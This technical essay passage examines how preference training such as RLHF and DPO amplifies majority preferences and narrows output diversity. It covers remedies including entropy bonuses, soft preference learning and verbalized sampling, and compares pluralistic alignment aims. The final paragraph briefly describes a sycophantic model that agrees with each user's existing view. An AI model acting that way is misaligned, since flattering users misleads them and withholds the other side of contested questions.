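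Whether the amplification is a fault depends on why people split 60/40, and the comparisons don't show that. If 60% of people always prefer "Luna", the policy ignores the other 40%. But if one name is better and each rater picks it only 60% of the time, the policy is right far more often than any single rater. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Asking the same people twice would help separate the two cases, since people with a settled taste would repeat their choice.

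### How the reference model skews the result

The 2024 paper that introduced the term "preference collapse" showed that the optimal policy can misrepresent people's preferences even with a perfect reward model and $\beta = 1$. At that setting, the policy's odds between two answers are the reference model's odds times the odds among people. If the reference model favours "Felix" over "Luna" by 99 to 1 and 60% of people prefer "Luna", the optimal policy still answers "Felix" 98.5% of the time.

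They found such lopsided odds in practice. When they sampled two responses to a prompt from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. If so, the comparison exaggerates the problem, because an opinion can be common even when each of the many long answers that express it is very improbable.

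Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, a family that includes forward and reverse KL, doesn't remove the bias. The optimum is still the reference probability times some function of the reward, so an uneven reference model still skews it. The objective also still amplifies the majority. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, a forward KL penalty turns the 60% majority into 89%.

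Both groups blame the KL penalty, whereas Sinha and colleagues blame maximising expected reward. The formula supports Sinha and colleagues on amplification, since the exponent $1/\beta$ grows as the penalty weakens. The penalty does pull the trained model towards the reference model's own tendencies.

### Matching the reward model's preferences

The preference-collapse researchers worked out which penalty would make the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, with each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$. Suppose training maximises the average of $r(y) + R(\pi(y))$ for some function $R$. At the optimum, $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ has the same value for every response. In the desired policy, $r$ equals $\log \pi$ plus a constant, so

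$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}, \qquad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ have the same average for every policy, so they don't affect the optimum. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the entropy, so the regularizer reduces to an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference model. The policy then answers "Luna" 60% of the time, no matter how rarely the reference model did. This guarantee assumes that the network can represent any distribution, that training finds the optimum, and that the reward model is accurate.

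Without a reference model, though, the text lost fluency. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of over 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF, and the method made Llama-2-7B repeat a single word over and over. The researchers therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest.

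They tested this conditional version by sampling two responses per prompt and measuring the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over the pair. For Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, the divergence fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57. For the smaller model at $\beta = 0.1$, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. But they divided the rewards by $\beta$ first, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy was matching preferences that the division had already amplified.

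A divergence of 1.57 is still a poor match. A policy that always chose the response the reward model gives a 21% chance would score about the same. The method also did not make the output more varied. At the threshold that gave 1.57, entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 for ordinary RLHF, and the responses were more than twice as long.

The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. A complete 100-token response is not normally that probable, so the thresholds presumably apply to single tokens, whereas the guarantee applies to whole responses.

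A policy can perfectly match people's preferences between individual responses and still misrepresent how their opinions are divided. Suppose 60% of people prefer any statement of opinion A to any statement of opinion B, but there are 100 good ways to word A and 1,000 to word B. If the policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^r$, it expresses B 87% of the time. A reference model partly corrects for this, since having more possible wordings does not by itself raise an opinion's total probability under that model.

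### Separating variety from the pull of the reference model

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but control its influence separately. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy writes text that the reference model finds improbable, minus the policy's entropy. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the entropy a weight of $\alpha$ and the cross-entropy a weight of $\beta$. This is the same as adding an entropy bonus with a coefficient of $\alpha - \beta$ to the usual KL penalty, so the optimum is

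$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right).$$

With $\alpha = \beta$ this is ordinary RLHF. If $\beta$ stays at 0.1, raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers the share of "Luna" from 98% to 88%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 60%. The drawback is that the reference probabilities are now raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, a sentence to which the reference model assigns a million times the probability of a piece of gibberish is only four times as likely in the output, unless the reward model also scores them differently. The researchers got the best results with $\alpha$ between these extremes.

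The optimum is also the DPO policy with every response's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$, so $\alpha/\beta$ works like a sampling temperature for whole responses. An ordinary temperature flattens the distribution at every token, so the risk of a mistake accumulates over the response. If the chance of a nonsensical token rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token response contains none falls from 82% to 13%. A temperature for whole responses keeps the responses in the same order of probability.

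In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's preference data, sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, and plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity. In all nine combinations, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method they tried. Very high values of $\alpha$ lowered quality, but the responses never became mostly nonsense.

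Variety helped only on hard mathematics problems, while ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium ones. On school maths problems that another model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve, soft preference learning with 128 attempts outperformed DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4%. It needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

The third experiment tested calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. On two multiple-choice tests, DPO made the model more overconfident than it was after supervised fine-tuning. With $\alpha$ slightly above $\beta$, the model was better calibrated and more accurate than with DPO. These three experiments are good evidence that the extra entropy is useful, but they don't test whether a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population.

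### A small preference for familiar text

Amplification also matters when raters share a slight bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to annotators' liking for familiar text. (They are not the group behind NoveltyBench.) They cite psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and judge easily processed statements to be truer and better. They model the reward as the response's true value plus $w \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, using the base model's probability as a measure of how typical the text is. The optimum becomes

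$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + w/\beta} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If several answers are equally good, any positive $w$ makes the common ones more common still, whereas equal rewards would leave their proportions unchanged.

To estimate $w$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from a dataset in which people had rated correctness and helpfulness separately. They tested whether the response with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07.

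These numbers don't fit directly into the formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average log-probability per token equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is about 1.06, not the 6.7 you would get by using 0.57 directly.

The bias can still matter. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 times the odds of winning, a 59% majority. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, so the more typical response becomes 33 times as likely relative to its rival as under the reference model.

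Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help because, as Skobelev and colleagues note, even a perfectly estimated reward preserves the bias. It's less certain that raters like familiarity itself, because text to which a model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organised, and matching on correctness doesn't rule this out.

The bias also can't explain predictability that appears before preference training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two 7-billion-parameter model families write short stories at each training stage, and measured how surprising each family's stories were to the other family's base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the stories 9.2% less surprising in one family and 24.9% in the other. After DPO, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%, so preference training hadn't made the stories any more predictable to the other family's base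 model. However, the DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT ones to each family's own final model, so DPO did move the writing towards a style of its own.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. A collapsed model gives its most likely reply to any request, but here the most likely reply contains five jokes. In theory, the stated probabilities could reproduce the base model's distribution, although the model may state the wrong ones.

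*Verbalized Sampling* compares this prompt with a direct request and with a request for a list without probabilities. The diversity score is the average embedding distance, expressed as a percentage. Human raters scored pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Diversity, direct | List | List with probabilities | Human rating, direct | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
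| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced 59% to 89% of the gain in the automatic score. Human raters of stories saw almost no benefit from a plain list, so the probabilities mattered more in their ratings. Another language model rated quality about 1 point out of 100 lower for poems and jokes and 3 points lower for stories. Larger models gained more variety than smaller ones.

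*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, was less favourable, reporting that verbalized sampling does about as well as, or worse than, asking for a list of answers. On simple questions with many answers, with 100 answers per question, adding probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

A prompt can bring back variety, which suggests that training hides it without erasing it. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 1.1 million poems by 16 open models. The poems were often repetitive, but the models produced novel ones when sampled enough. On rare or unusual prompts, the models' variety approached that of human poets.

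### Narrower opinions

Most evidence that alignment narrows the opinions models express comes from opinion surveys. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a study of two model families whose answers resembled those of human populations less after alignment. In another study, aligned models put most of their probability on a few answer choices, while people's answers were spread out. The *Roadmap*'s own tests fit the same pattern. They compared models' answers with those of people in Japan and the United States, and with a global sample's answers to a personality questionnaire. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites further work in which alignment favoured majority or culturally dominant views.

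These comparisons cover alignment training as a whole, so they can't show how much of the narrowing comes from the exponent $1/\beta$. Some of it could have come from supervised fine-tuning, which removed much of the variety from the Olmo models.

A model can also vary less between answers while presenting more views within each one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compares Llama 2 before and after alignment on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, using five answers per question. The base model usually argued for either yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides and did so consistently. The chat model therefore scores lower on variety between answers, but someone who reads only one answer learns more from it.

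### When a model should match the spread of preferences

Matching a population is the right aim when the task is to imitate it, such as predicting survey results or simulating a group of customers. It also makes sense when many people will use the output and sameness is itself a drawback, as with stories or names.

For a single request, matching the population's preferences makes the average user less satisfied than always giving the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer the name "Luna" and 40% prefer "Felix". If the model always suggests "Luna", 60% of users get the name they prefer. If it suggests "Luna" 60% of the time and "Felix" 40%, regardless of who is asking, only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ do. A model with some information about each user's taste could do better than either, and researchers call this aim steerable pluralism. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization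 Properties* (2026), which tries to match populations, acknowledges that other aims may be equally valuable in other settings.

On factual questions, a model should not reproduce the spread of opinion among raters. If 40% of raters believe a misconception, a preference-matched model repeats it 40% of the time, while the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ repeats it only 2% of the time. If 60% believe it, the optimal policy repeats it 98% of the time. Neither policy can replace a reward that depends on the truth. The paper that proposed preference matching recommends it only for prompts with no single correct answer. When the evidence is uncertain, a model can also state the uncertainty in every answer instead of giving different answers to different people.

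On contested questions, one alternative is Overton pluralism, in which each answer sets out several defensible views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines these as the views society considers acceptable, which change as norms do. Presenting several views avoids giving each user one opinion at random, but somebody must decide which views are acceptable, and a view held by few people may be left out.

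*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model may also reproduce a population's overall spread of opinion while agreeing with whatever each person already thinks. If 60% of users hold one view and 40% the opposite, a model that always agrees with the user produces a perfect 60/40 split but fails every user by never presenting the other side's argument.
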